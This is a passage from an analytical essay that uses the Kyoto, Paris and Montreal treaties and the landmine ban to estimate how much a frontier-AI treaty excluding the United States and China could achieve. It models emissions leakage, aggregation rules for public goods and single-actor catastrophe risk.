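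The combined American and Chinese share of emissions has risen by seven or eight percentage points since governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter almost twenty years ago. The American share fell from 23.1 per cent in 1990 to about 13 per cent in 2020, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Carbon Emissions by Country, 1965-2020*. It fell mostly because emissions grew in other countries.

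The Herfindahl index for carbon dioxide is about 0.13, a quarter of the figure for AI compute and roughly what it would be if eight countries emitted equal amounts. Countries that each emit less than 2 per cent of the total together emit 32.8 per cent, slightly more than China. Small states can therefore contribute a lot to cutting emissions, but they have almost no frontier AI to give up.

### How Russia came to decide Kyoto's fate

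The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits only for industrialised countries, which together were to bring their 2008–2012 emissions at least 5 per cent below the 1990 level. The encyclopedia article *Kyoto Protocol* lists national targets ranging from a cut of 8 per cent for members of the European Union to an increase of 10 per cent for Iceland. The American target was a cut of 7 per cent.

China joined the Kyoto Protocol, but neither it nor any other developing country had an emissions target. In 1997 China emitted about 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the United States about 20, so the exemption seemed fair to most governments. But in July of that year the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without limiting those of developing countries over the same period. President Clinton signed the protocol but, according to EBSCO, never submitted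 it to the Senate because of this opposition. George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001.

The protocol could take effect only after at least 55 states had ratified it. According to the United Nations treaty record, the industrialised countries among them also had to account for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1 per cent of those emissions and Russia 17.4 per cent. Without the United States, the highest possible total was

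100 − 36.1 = 63.9 per cent,

which left a margin of 8.9 percentage points. If Russia had refused as well, the total would have been

63.9 − 17.4 = 46.5 per cent,

and the protocol could not have taken effect. Had the United States joined, the others could have done without Russia, because the total would still have been 82.6 per cent. Japan, with 8.5 per cent, fell just short of being able to block the protocol alone.

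By 2004 the industrialised states that had ratified the Kyoto Protocol accounted for about 44 per cent. Russia's ratification that November raised the total to about 62 per cent, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* describes Russia's ratification as vital after the American withdrawal.

Russia used this position well. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin responded that Russia would speed up ratification of the protocol. The protocol required little of Russia, which only had to keep its emissions at the 1990 level. They were already about a third lower because its industry had collapsed with the Soviet Union, so Russia had spare emission allowances that it could hope to sell.

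The rule kept the protocol from taking effect when only a few small emitters had ratified it. But once the largest emitter had refused to ratify, the rule gave the next largest a great deal of bargaining power. A similar rule for frontier AI, with a threshold of 55 per cent of the world's compute, would let the United States block a treaty alone.

### What happened to emissions

All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period complied with it, nine of them by buying credits for reductions made elsewhere. As a group they had promised to emit 4 per cent less than in 1990, and they emitted about 24 per cent less. Most of the difference came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc in the early 1990s, before the protocol was negotiated, and some of the rest came from the 2008 financial crisis.

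The 36 countries produced only about 24 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2010. A treaty without China and the United States could in theory have covered about 60 per cent. Kyoto covered far less because most of its more than 190 parties had no emissions limit.

World greenhouse gas emissions rose by 19 per cent, from 40.7 to 48.6 billion tonnes, between 2005, when the Kyoto Protocol took effect, and 2015, according to the European Commission's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026). These totals count other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, and exclude forests and land use. Over the same period, the countries that now make up the European Union cut their emissions by 0.67 billion tonnes, while the rest of the world added 8.5 billion tonnes.

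China accounted for around 60 per cent of the world's increase in carbon dioxide emissions between 1997 and 2012. Its own emissions nearly tripled, from about 3.5 to 9.8 billion tonnes a year. The United States was outside the protocol, but its emissions fell by several per cent over the same period, mainly because of the recession and because cheap shale gas replaced coal. A state's emissions therefore depend on much more than whether it has joined a treaty.

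Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2012, and Japan, New Zealand and Russia refused new targets for its second period, which ran to 2020. The amendment that created the second period came into force on the last day of that period.

#### How much leaked

Leakage can happen in two ways. A steelworks in a country with emissions limits may lose orders to one in a country without them. Countries with limits may also buy less coal and oil, which lowers the world price and leads other countries to burn more. Economists usually express leakage as a rate, the increase in emissions outside the agreement divided by the cut inside it. At a rate of 12 per cent, a cut of 100 million tonnes lowers world emissions by 88 million tonnes.

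*The role of border carbon adjustment in unilateral climate policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compares twelve economic models of emissions cuts by rich countries. In these models, higher emissions elsewhere offset an average of 12 per cent of the cuts, with a range of 5 to 19 per cent. These are simulations, and their results depend on assumptions about how easily trade and fuel prices adjust.

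Studies of actual outcomes disagree more. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, examined 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. They estimate that Kyoto targets lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but did not lower its carbon footprint, the emissions from making everything that its people consume. If they are right, emissions from producing imports offset the domestic cut, and leakage was close to complete. However, China joined the World Trade Organization in the middle of this period, and its exports grew greatly for reasons unrelated to Kyoto. The study tries to separate the two effects, which is difficult.

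Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no sign of leakage from European manufacturing in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, a study of the EU's market in emission permits. In the years they examined, permits were cheap and governments gave industry many of them for free, so companies had little reason to move. The best general estimate of leakage under moderate limits is 5 to 20 per cent, but nobody has observed what happens when some states impose severe limits for decades.

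### The 2014 announcement and the Paris Agreement

In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below the 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would stop rising by about 2030. This at least partly answered the Senate's 1997 complaint, since China now accepted that its emissions had to peak.

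The Paris Agreement followed thirteen months later. Kyoto had set fixed targets for only some countries, but under Paris every party writes its own pledge and is supposed to replace it with a stronger one every five years. The duty to submit a pledge is binding, but a party that misses its target faces no penalty. These terms made the agreement easy to join and let Obama accept it without a Senate vote.

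Negotiators agreed in Warsaw in 2013 that countries would set their own contributions, a year before the announcement by Obama and Xi that often gets much of the credit for the Paris Agreement. The announcement showed that the two largest emitters would use this design, which made it harder for other countries to justify waiting.

Their support also mattered for the agreement's entry into force, which required ratification by at least 55 parties with at least 55 per cent of world emissions. In the official table, China had 20.1 per cent and the United States 17.9 per cent, which left 62 per cent for everyone else. Russia had 7.5 per cent, so it could again have blocked the agreement if both had stayed out. Instead, Obama and Xi ratified together in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later. Russia did not join until 2019.

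The United States missed its 2025 emissions target by a wide margin, but China's emissions may peak early. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that Chinese emissions will fall by 0.9 per cent this year after two years of slow growth, though one of the project's researchers cautions that a single year's drop is not a peak unless structural change caused it.

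### After the American withdrawals

Donald Trump first took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in November 2020, and Joe Biden rejoined three months later. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the United States gave notice. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) records that notice. Schonhardt (2026), in *So long, Paris*, notes that no other country has left. Iran, Libya and Yemen never became parties.

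The United States is also leaving the 1992 convention underlying Kyoto and Paris. It gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) lists the effective date as a year later, so it is still a party in December 2026. It sent no official delegation to the last two annual climate conferences, although members of Congress and state governors attended the one in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that they promised the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement "with humility".

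Other governments have mostly kept to the procedure. By the end of 2025, 128 parties with about 78 per cent of world emissions had submitted new pledges, according to UNDP, the UN's development agency. That share seems to include the United States. Biden's government had filed an American pledge in December 2024, and UNDP names only Argentina and India as missing from the G20 group of large economies. Without the United States, the share is about two thirds. In September 2025, China pledged to cut its emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. This was its first promise of an absolute reduction, but many analysts had hoped for much more.

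The pledges are weak. If governments kept all of them, emissions would be 11 to 15 per cent lower in 2035 than in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme's annual assessment, as reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Holding warming to a peak of 1.7–1.8°C would take a 45 per cent cut. The assessment also shows that emissions growth slowed from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. The slowdown roughly coincides with the Paris Agreement, but also with falling prices for clean energy and slower growth in Chinese heavy industry.

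The estimated effect of the American exit on temperature is small. The UN assessment's lead author told the Associated Press that the change in US policy would probably add 0.1°C by 2100, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 0.06–0.07°C for the loss of the American targets. The two figures are effectively one estimate, because the UN used the Tracker's data. That estimate assumes that other governments don't weaken their own policies in response. The Tracker singles out Canada and New Zealand, both still parties to Paris, for rolling back theirs.

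American emissions rose by about 133 million tonnes in 2025, which was 70 per cent of the combined increase of all the countries whose emissions went up. The Global Carbon Project expects American carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 1.3 per cent in 2026, mainly because coal use had jumped the year before. Neither change has much to do with the legal date of withdrawal.

Negotiations have continued, with poor results. In Antalya the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable states rejected the main agreement because it did not clearly call for curbs on fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). About 80 countries signed up to a separate goal of getting 35 per cent of final energy from electricity by 2035. The same dispute over fossil fuels ran through earlier conferences that American delegates attended, so American absence does not explain the deadlock. But that absence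 removed a source of money and pressure. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) quotes the Ghanaian who leads a group of African negotiators as saying "we all listened" when it was the Americans' turn to speak.

### The ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It is the most successful environmental treaty and, unlike Kyoto, included the largest producers from the start.

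In the mid-1980s the United States made roughly 30 per cent of the world's CFCs, and the countries of the European Community together made about 45 per cent. One American company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world total. If the Community counts as one producer, CFC production was nearly as concentrated as AI compute is, though no single European country came close to the American share. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only if states accounting for two thirds of world consumption joined, so it would have failed to do so if both the Americans and the Europeans had stayed out.

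The United States had strong reasons of its own to join the Montreal Protocol. A 1988 assessment by its Environmental Protection Agency put the benefits to Americans at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, and the costs at $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) contrasts this with an economic model in which the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the country $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. More recent research puts the damage from climate change much higher, but the low estimate is closer to what American opponents of Kyoto believed at the time.

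DuPont also had business reasons to support an international limit on CFCs. They brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it was developing substitutes that it could sell at a higher price. It expected Congress to restrict CFCs anyway, and an international limit would bind its foreign competitors too. European producers were more reluctant, but gave way after scientists confirmed a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and the United States threatened to restrict imports.

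The protocol restricted trade with states that did not join.

1. From 1990, parties could not import CFCs from non-parties.
2. From 1993, they could not export CFCs to non-parties.
3. They also stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, from non-parties.
4. A non-party that could show that it was keeping to the limits anyway was exempt.

A non-party that made refrigerators would thus lose its customers in member states, and one that made no CFCs would lose its suppliers. Each country that joined made staying out more expensive for the rest. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid for their new equipment. Donors promised to raise the fund from $160 million to $240 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

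The effect of the trade rules is hard to separate from that of the money, because nearly every state joined before the rules had done much harm. By 2009 every member of the United Nations was a party. The parties have since ended about 99 per cent of their production and use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, though there has been cheating. After 2012, monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected new emissions of one banned CFC from eastern China, and these largely stopped after the findings became public.

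The trade rules worked because the treaty included the American and European markets. Kyoto had no such rules, and its parties would have found them hard to impose on the United States, then the world's largest importer. The parties to an AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same difficulty imposing trade restrictions on those two countries.

### Partial cuts and cheaper alternatives

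A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever someone emits it, so every cut helps, in proportion to its size. Suppose that Kyoto's 36 countries, with 24 per cent of emissions, had cut 10 per cent because of the protocol, and that 12 per cent of this had leaked. World emissions would have been

0.24 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.12) ≈ 2.1 per cent

lower than otherwise. That is a real reduction, though small beside the growth in the countries that had no targets.

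States that act first can have a larger effect by making clean technology cheaper for everyone. Germany began guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity in 2000, and other European countries followed. Their subsidies created a market for panels, Chinese factories expanded to supply it, and the price of panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s. Utilities in Texas now build solar farms because they are cheap, regardless of the president's position on the Paris Agreement.

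Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles met two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand in 2026, and half of the emissions they avoided were in China, according to the Global Carbon Project. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) reports that 40 economies grew over the past decade while their fossil emissions fell significantly, up from 22 in the decade before. Climate treaties explain only part of this progress. Germany passed its solar law five years before the Kyoto Protocol took effect, and China built its solar industry mainly to make money and import less fuel. A treaty on frontier AI could spread in this way only if its members developed something that American and Chinese companies would prefer to more powerful models.

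Even large cuts by willing states have a small effect compared with the actions of the biggest emitters. The European Union has reduced its greenhouse gas emissions by 36 per cent since 1990 and now produces 5.8 per cent of the world total. Eliminating its remaining emissions would offset only a little over half of the growth in world emissions since 2015.

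## Why does the same share outside a treaty matter more for some risks than for others?

Germany can slow global warming a little by burning less coal, whatever China does. But if Germany decides not to build a dangerous AI system, it gains no protection from one that a company in California or Hangzhou builds. A treaty that left out the same share of the activity in both cases could therefore achieve far more against warming than against dangerous AI, because warming depends on total emissions, while a single AI system could cause the harm.

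Local harm falls where people use the regulated thing, as with landmines. Additive harm grows with the total amount of an activity, so every reduction helps. A single-actor risk is one that a state, company or group can bring about alone, whatever others do.

### The cases side by side

An asterisk marks a cell where measures disagree.

| Case | States able to do it | Share of the two leading states | Did those two join? | Where the harm falls | Kind of harm |
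|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mines | About 50 have made them, about 126 have owned them* | 61% of today's stock (Russia, Pakistan)* | No | Where someone lays them, in at least 58 states and territories* | Local |
| Nuclear weapons | 9 have them, more could build them* | 86% of warheads (Russia, United States) | Non-Proliferation Treaty: yes. 2017 ban: no | The country under attack, possibly the world | Single-actor risk |
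| Greenhouse gases | All | 41–45% (China, United States)* | Kyoto: only China, without a limit. Paris: both, but the United States has left | Everywhere, whatever the source | Additive |
| Frontier AI | 2 lead, 7 places made notable models in 2025* | 82% of compute, 75–90% on other measures (United States, China)* | No treaty exists | Depends on the harm | All three |

The mine figures are the least reliable, since the 61 per cent leaves out the mines that members of the mine ban have already destroyed. The United Nations counts at least 58 contaminated states and territories, according to Euronews' *At least 58 states and territories contaminated by landmines, UN says* (2026), while the clearance charity MAG counts 65. The table omits cluster munitions because states outside the cluster munitions ban don't declare their stocks.

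The share held by two states is a poor guide to how the treaties fared. Two states had 94 per cent of the declared chemical weapons, a larger share than in any row above, but both joined the ban and destroyed their stockpiles. When the leading states stay out of a treaty, the damage depends largely on the factor in the last column.

### How separate efforts combine

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it, including people who did nothing to provide it. They used to assume that the amount available was the sum of what each person contributed. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can also combine in other ways. With contributions x₁ to xₙ, the shared result X could be

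- the sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- the weakest link: X = the smallest contribution
- the best shot: X = the largest contribution

The same shortfall by one country has different effects under the three rules. Suppose three countries can each contribute up to 9 units of effort, and two contribute 9 while the third contributes only 1. Under the sum rule they get 19 of a possible 27, or 70 per cent. Under the weakest-link rule they get 1 of a possible 9, or 11 per cent, and under the best-shot rule they get all 9.

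Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, gives examples of each rule in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases add up. The polio vaccines were a best shot, since an American charity paid for the research and the whole world could use the results. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because one country that still has it can reinfect the others.

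Smallpox shows how demanding the weakest-link rule is. Eradication cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease, and it saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Barrett puts the ratio of benefits to costs at 459 to 1, yet the campaign nearly failed. Spreading an activity across many states would therefore not help a treaty solve a weakest-link problem, because each additional state would be another that could make the treaty fail.

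People do seem to cooperate better under the weakest-link rule, though, because anyone who slackens lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. Hirshleifer predicted that free-riding, or leaving the effort to others, would be rarest when the weakest link decides the result and most common when the best shot does. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in experiments where participants chose one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it. This is only mildly encouraging for AI, because participants in an experiment know the payoffs, whereas governments disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all.

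A ban requires states to refrain from something. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces Barrett's later classification, which puts such restraint in its own category, "mutual restraint", and includes nuclear non-proliferation in it. Restraint follows the weakest-link rule if one breach is enough to cause the whole harm, and the sum rule if no single breach matters much, as with emissions.

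Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, find that all three rules apply to AI. They treat dangerous development as a weakest-link problem, since an unsafe system anywhere could threaten everyone. A breakthrough in safety research, such as a way to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended, would be a best shot. A group of states with no frontier AI could in principle make that breakthrough, and their small share of the world's compute wouldn't reduce its value. But some safety research requires advanced models, and some makes models more capable. The American and Chinese laboratories would also have to adopt the result.

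### Treaties that must enforce themselves

No court or police force can make a state keep its promises. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore asks which treaties states would keep if each acted only in its own interest. In both of his models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem.

A worked example shows why. Barrett, in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, imagines ten identical countries that all suffer from the same pollution. Each benefits from everyone's cuts but pays only for its own:

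net benefit = wQ − cq²/2

Here Q is the total cut, q is the country's own cut, w is the benefit from each unit of the total, and c determines how fast costs rise. Barrett sets w at 10 and c at 0.25. A country acting alone cuts until one more unit would cost it more than the 10 it gains, which happens at q = w/c = 40. Treaty members take each other's gains into account, so each of k members cuts 40k.

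| Members | Cut by each member | Net benefit of a member | Net benefit of an outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A treaty with four members is unstable because each member gets 5,600 but would get 6,200 by leaving and becoming an outsider to a treaty of three. With three members, a country gets 4,600 whether it stays or leaves, so none has a reason to leave. This stable treaty achieves only 12 per cent of what full cooperation would add (19,200 of 162,000).

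Kyoto and Paris have far more than three members, so the example can't be used to forecast membership. Barrett derives treaties with many members from other assumptions about costs and benefits, but only where cooperation adds little to what states would have done anyway. That fits Kyoto fairly well, since most of its parties had no emissions limit. The example also covers only one period and leaves out new technology, whereas *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) models countries that invest in green technology over time.

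The three-member treaty holds because the remaining members cut pollution less when someone leaves (80 each instead of 120), and the leaver suffers from the extra pollution. Members of a treaty against superintelligence could not use this threat. If Japan left, South Korea would hardly punish it by starting a project that South Korea itself considered a danger to everyone. According to Barrett's chapter for the Task Force, a threat works only if it is severe and if those who make it would be better off carrying it out. An AI treaty would need penalties other than resuming the dangerous activity.

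### Additive harm

For additive harm, the effect of a treaty on the world total is

reduction = coverage × cut × (1 − leakage)

The states other than China and the United States produce about 55 per cent of fossil carbon dioxide. If all of them halved their emissions and 10 per cent of the cut leaked to the two outsiders, the world total would fall by

0.55 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 25 per cent.

In this formula, the reduction is proportional to coverage, so a treaty that leaves out 45 per cent of emissions loses 45 per cent of its possible effect. A treaty that halved AI compute in the same states would cover 18 per cent of the world total and lower it by about 8 per cent. For a harm that grows in proportion to computing, such as emissions from the power stations that supply data centres, that would be a modest but real gain.

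Leakage could be higher for AI than for carbon dioxide. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects some companies in member states to move research abroad, and less careful firms outside the treaty to undercut those inside. It worries most about researchers, because so few can advance frontier AI that a handful could transform a programme outside the treaty. Blomquist and colleagues call developers' moves to places with lighter rules "regulatory flight".

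But most frontier work is already in the United States and China, so a treaty without them could drive little more work there. Even if all the compute that members gave up reappeared in those two countries, their total would grow by only about 11 per cent (9 ÷ 82). The treaty would then achieve nothing, but it would not make things much worse unless the researchers who moved mattered more than the chips.

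### Single-actor risk

Coverage is the wrong measure for an event that one actor can cause alone. What matters is the chance that at least one of them does. If q₁ is the first actor's chance of causing the event, q₂ the second's and so on, and these chances are independent of each other, then

P = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

The product is the chance that nobody causes it, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that somebody does. Take some invented values: 0.30 for the United States, 0.20 for China and 0.02 for all other states together. Then

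P = 1 − (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 45 per cent.

| Who stops completely | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 45% |
| All states except the United States and China | 44% |
| China only | 31% |
| The United States only | 22% |
| The United States and China | 2% |

A treaty among nearly 200 states lowers the risk by one percentage point, while an agreement between two states lowers it by 43.

#### What drives the result

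This result comes mostly from the invented values rather than the formula. When each actor's chance is small, the formula gives almost the same answer as adding the chances together. Ten actors with a 1 per cent chance each create a total risk of 9.6 per cent, which falls to 4.9 per cent if five of them stop. A treaty that covers half the actors then removes about half the risk, as it would for emissions.

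When each actor has a large chance of causing an event, halving the number of actors reduces the overall risk by much less than half. If ten actors each have a 30 per cent chance, the event is 97 per cent likely. If five of them stop, it is still 83 per cent likely, a reduction of one seventh. A partial treaty is therefore weakest where each state outside it is dangerous, whether those states are few or many. It does reasonably well against a large number of small, separate risks.

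The example also assumes that the risks from different developers are independent, which is doubtful. American and Chinese laboratories use similar methods, so a flaw in those methods could affect both. In the extreme case, anything that would make a weaker developer's system go wrong would make a stronger one's go wrong too. The total risk then equals the largest single risk, 30 per cent. It stays at 30 per cent if all the smaller states stop, and falls to 20 per cent if only the United States stops.

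#### Racing

Each country's chance of causing a disaster can also depend on what the others do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a contest between the United States and China would weaken safety practices and regulation in a race to the bottom. If so, each country's chance is higher because the other is competing. If the United States stopped and China, under less pressure, halved its own chance to 0.10, the remaining risk would be 12 per cent instead of 22.

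China could also do the opposite. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. Under some conditions, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the trailing state races because it sees an opening to overtake. If an American pause raised China's chance from 0.20 to 0.35, the remaining risk would be 36 per cent, and the pause would achieve less than half of what the table shows. In either case, a treaty among all the other states would not affect the race.

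#### Diffusion

If frontier AI became cheaper to build, more actors could cause a disaster. Suppose ten more actors each had a 5 per cent chance of causing one. The chance that at least one of them would do so is 40 per cent, and the total risk would rise to 67 per cent. A treaty that stopped only those ten would reduce the total risk to 45 per cent, and a treaty that stopped only the United States and China would reduce it to 41 per cent. The two treaties would be almost equally useful, but neither would be enough.

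How soon this could happen depends mainly on how fast better methods reduce the need for chips. The MIRI team thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the advantage of a coalition that controlled the chip supply.

More actors would mean more danger even if all of them had good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several actors who each judge separately whether a project would benefit the world. Each makes an honest error, which may be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the project goes ahead if even one of them approves. If the project's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, each actor has a 16 per cent chance of mistakenly approving it. The chance that at least one does so is 29 per cent with two actors, about 50 per cent with four and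 58 per cent with five. Concentration reduces this risk because fewer actors can make the mistake.

### Which AI harms are of which kind

| Harm | Where it falls | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over superintelligence | Everywhere | Single-actor risk |
| Catastrophic misuse, such as an engineered disease | Potentially everywhere | Single-actor risk |
| Emissions from powering data centres | Everywhere | Additive |
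| Discrimination in decisions on loans, jobs or benefits | On the applicants | Local |
| Chatbots that harm children | Where the children live | Mostly local |
| Domestic surveillance | On the people under that government | Local |

Superintelligence is the clearest single-actor risk, at least for people who expect it to be uncontrollable. The MIRI team writes that one careless project outside a treaty would be enough to "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states". Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a harm to every state, including rivals of the one that caused it. Superintelligence would be a less clear example if other developers' systems could detect and contain a dangerous one, since the outcome would then depend on more than one actor.

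It is harder to judge how much the share outside a treaty matters for misuse, because users cause the harm, not developers. Once anyone can download a model, the number of people who could misuse it no longer depends on how many countries can train one. If a million people had the model and each had a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe with it, the total risk would be almost 10 per cent. A treaty could govern a developer's earlier decision about whether to publish a model, but one developer publishing is enough to make it widely available. Bostrom and colleagues give a precedent from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how to build a hydrogen bomb and all four were keeping it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism themselves and printed it.

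States can still reduce the damage at home. Barrett's chapter for the Task Force treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem, since a disease released in one country can reach all the others. He expects governments to spend too little on preventing an attack and more on limiting its effects, for example by storing vaccines. A treaty without the United States and China could help its members prepare in this way, but it could not stop American or Chinese companies from releasing the model.

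#### Harms that fall where people use AI

If a bank in Warsaw rejects borrowers based on an American model's recommendations, Poland can forbid the practice under its own law. Polish borrowers benefit at once, even though nobody in Poland trained the model. For harms like this, the share that matters is the share of AI use, and almost every country has some use to regulate. A treaty among countries that use AI can therefore work as the mine ban does, with each member making its own territory safer.

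It would also have some of the mine ban's weaknesses. The governments that most want to watch their citizens with AI are the least likely to sign a treaty against it, and other countries' restraint would not help the people they watch. Child safety is mostly but not entirely local, because a child in Portugal can use a chatbot that runs on servers abroad. Portugal can fine the company or block the service, but a determined teenager can get around a block.

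If a country can solve a problem alone, it may not need a treaty. Blomquist and colleagues warn against spending time on international agreements for safety measures that individual organisations can carry out themselves. They add that national rules often come before international ones. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to American reforms that later contributed to international standards, and aviation and food safety developed in a similar way. For local harms, a treaty mainly adds shared standards and more bargaining power with large foreign companies. These benefits are worth having, but they are not what supporters of a ban on superintelligence want from a treaty.

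#### When concentration matters

The comparison with the mine ban therefore fails only when the sources of harm are concentrated and the harm crosses borders. If two countries make all the systems for screening loan applications, every other country can still protect its own borrowers. If harm crosses borders but its sources are widely spread, as with carbon dioxide, a treaty without the two largest emitters loses part of its effect. But if two countries are the main source of a danger, and either could harm everyone, restraint by all the others achieves almost nothing.

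The argument is strongest against a treaty meant solely to prevent superintelligence and weak against rules for how people use AI. The mine ban is a fitting precedent only for the rules on use, even if an advocate cites it in support of both.

### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to calculate the chance of losing control of one. Forecasts of when such systems might arrive are also unstable. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but note that many now expect this within a decade. They also call current assessments of what AI can do imprecise and often wrong.

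Roussel and colleagues assumed in their model that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they based on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for human extinction is often around 5 per cent, but in one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty in these studies. The researchers surveyed were also judging the long-term effects of AI in general, while the figure in the model represents the risk from a state that races instead of pausing.

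This objection rules out precise claims about the size of the risk, but the ranking of the treaties is more robust. If all three invented chances are ten times too high, the total risk is 5.1 per cent instead of 45. A treaty that stopped the smaller states would lower it only to 4.9 per cent, while one that stopped the United States and China would lower it to 0.2 per cent.

To reverse the ranking, a critic would have to argue that the other states together are at least as dangerous as the two leaders. In the original example, their combined chance would have to be 44 per cent instead of 2. The concentration of compute and leading models makes that unlikely today but doesn't rule it out, because a small laboratory that skips its safety tests could be a greater risk than a large one that runs them.

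Someone who thinks all the chances are zero can reject both treaties against superintelligence without disputing the formula. They may still want rules on loan decisions, where a regulator can count the people wrongly refused.

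## What could a treaty written without the United States and China do?

A treaty joined by every state except the United States and China would cover about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute, counted by location. It would cover far less frontier training, almost all of which takes place in those two countries, according to Poleg's figures. Elsewhere, only South Korea makes more than one or two notable models a year. Its science ministry counts eight for 2025, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), which adds that the Korean models are not on a par with the best American or Chinese ones.

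### What members could restrict themselves

Members could limit what happens in data centres on their own soil, including those that American companies own, but they would find little frontier work there. Noetra, a Japanese venture building models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Even if each chip equals a dozen H100s, Noetra will have the equivalent of 330,000 H100s, little more than a quarter of what Colossus 2 has now. A limit would have to be set below the frontier to affect Noetra, and it would then mostly hold back factory robots.

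A treaty could also bind members' citizens abroad. MIRI's draft agreement forbids the people and companies of member states to fund, teach, supervise or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world. MIRI wrote this rule for a treaty that includes the United States and China, but in a treaty without them, Britain or India could use it to forbid their citizens to work on superintelligence in San Francisco. This would affect the leading laboratories directly, which limits on members' own data centres cannot do. But a researcher who stayed in California would be safe from arrest unless the United States agreed to extradition, so the rule would mainly deter people who wanted to return home.

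Members have more power over the AI that companies sell in their countries. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, wherever they train the models. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model just for Europe, so the safety tests it runs for Europe may cover the model it sells everywhere. Brookings agrees that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management".

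But market rules leave a large gap, because a company can train a powerful model and use it for its own research without ever offering it in Europe. A company could lose control of a superintelligence before selling anything, so market rules are much better suited to local harms.

Finally, members could promise not to become a third site of frontier development. Today the promise would prevent very little, and most members would give up nothing by making it. It would matter more if training became cheap enough for many states to afford, or if the United States and China later restricted their own developers, because companies could not escape those limits by moving to Canada or Singapore. But members would no longer be able to build a joint frontier laboratory, and they would lose the kind of bargaining power that states capable of building a nuclear bomb had in 1968.

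### The chip supply chain

Since its members would do so little frontier AI work themselves, a treaty meant to stop that work would have to put pressure on the United States and China. Its members could include several of the most important suppliers, but unlike the Montreal Protocol's members, they would not include the largest market.

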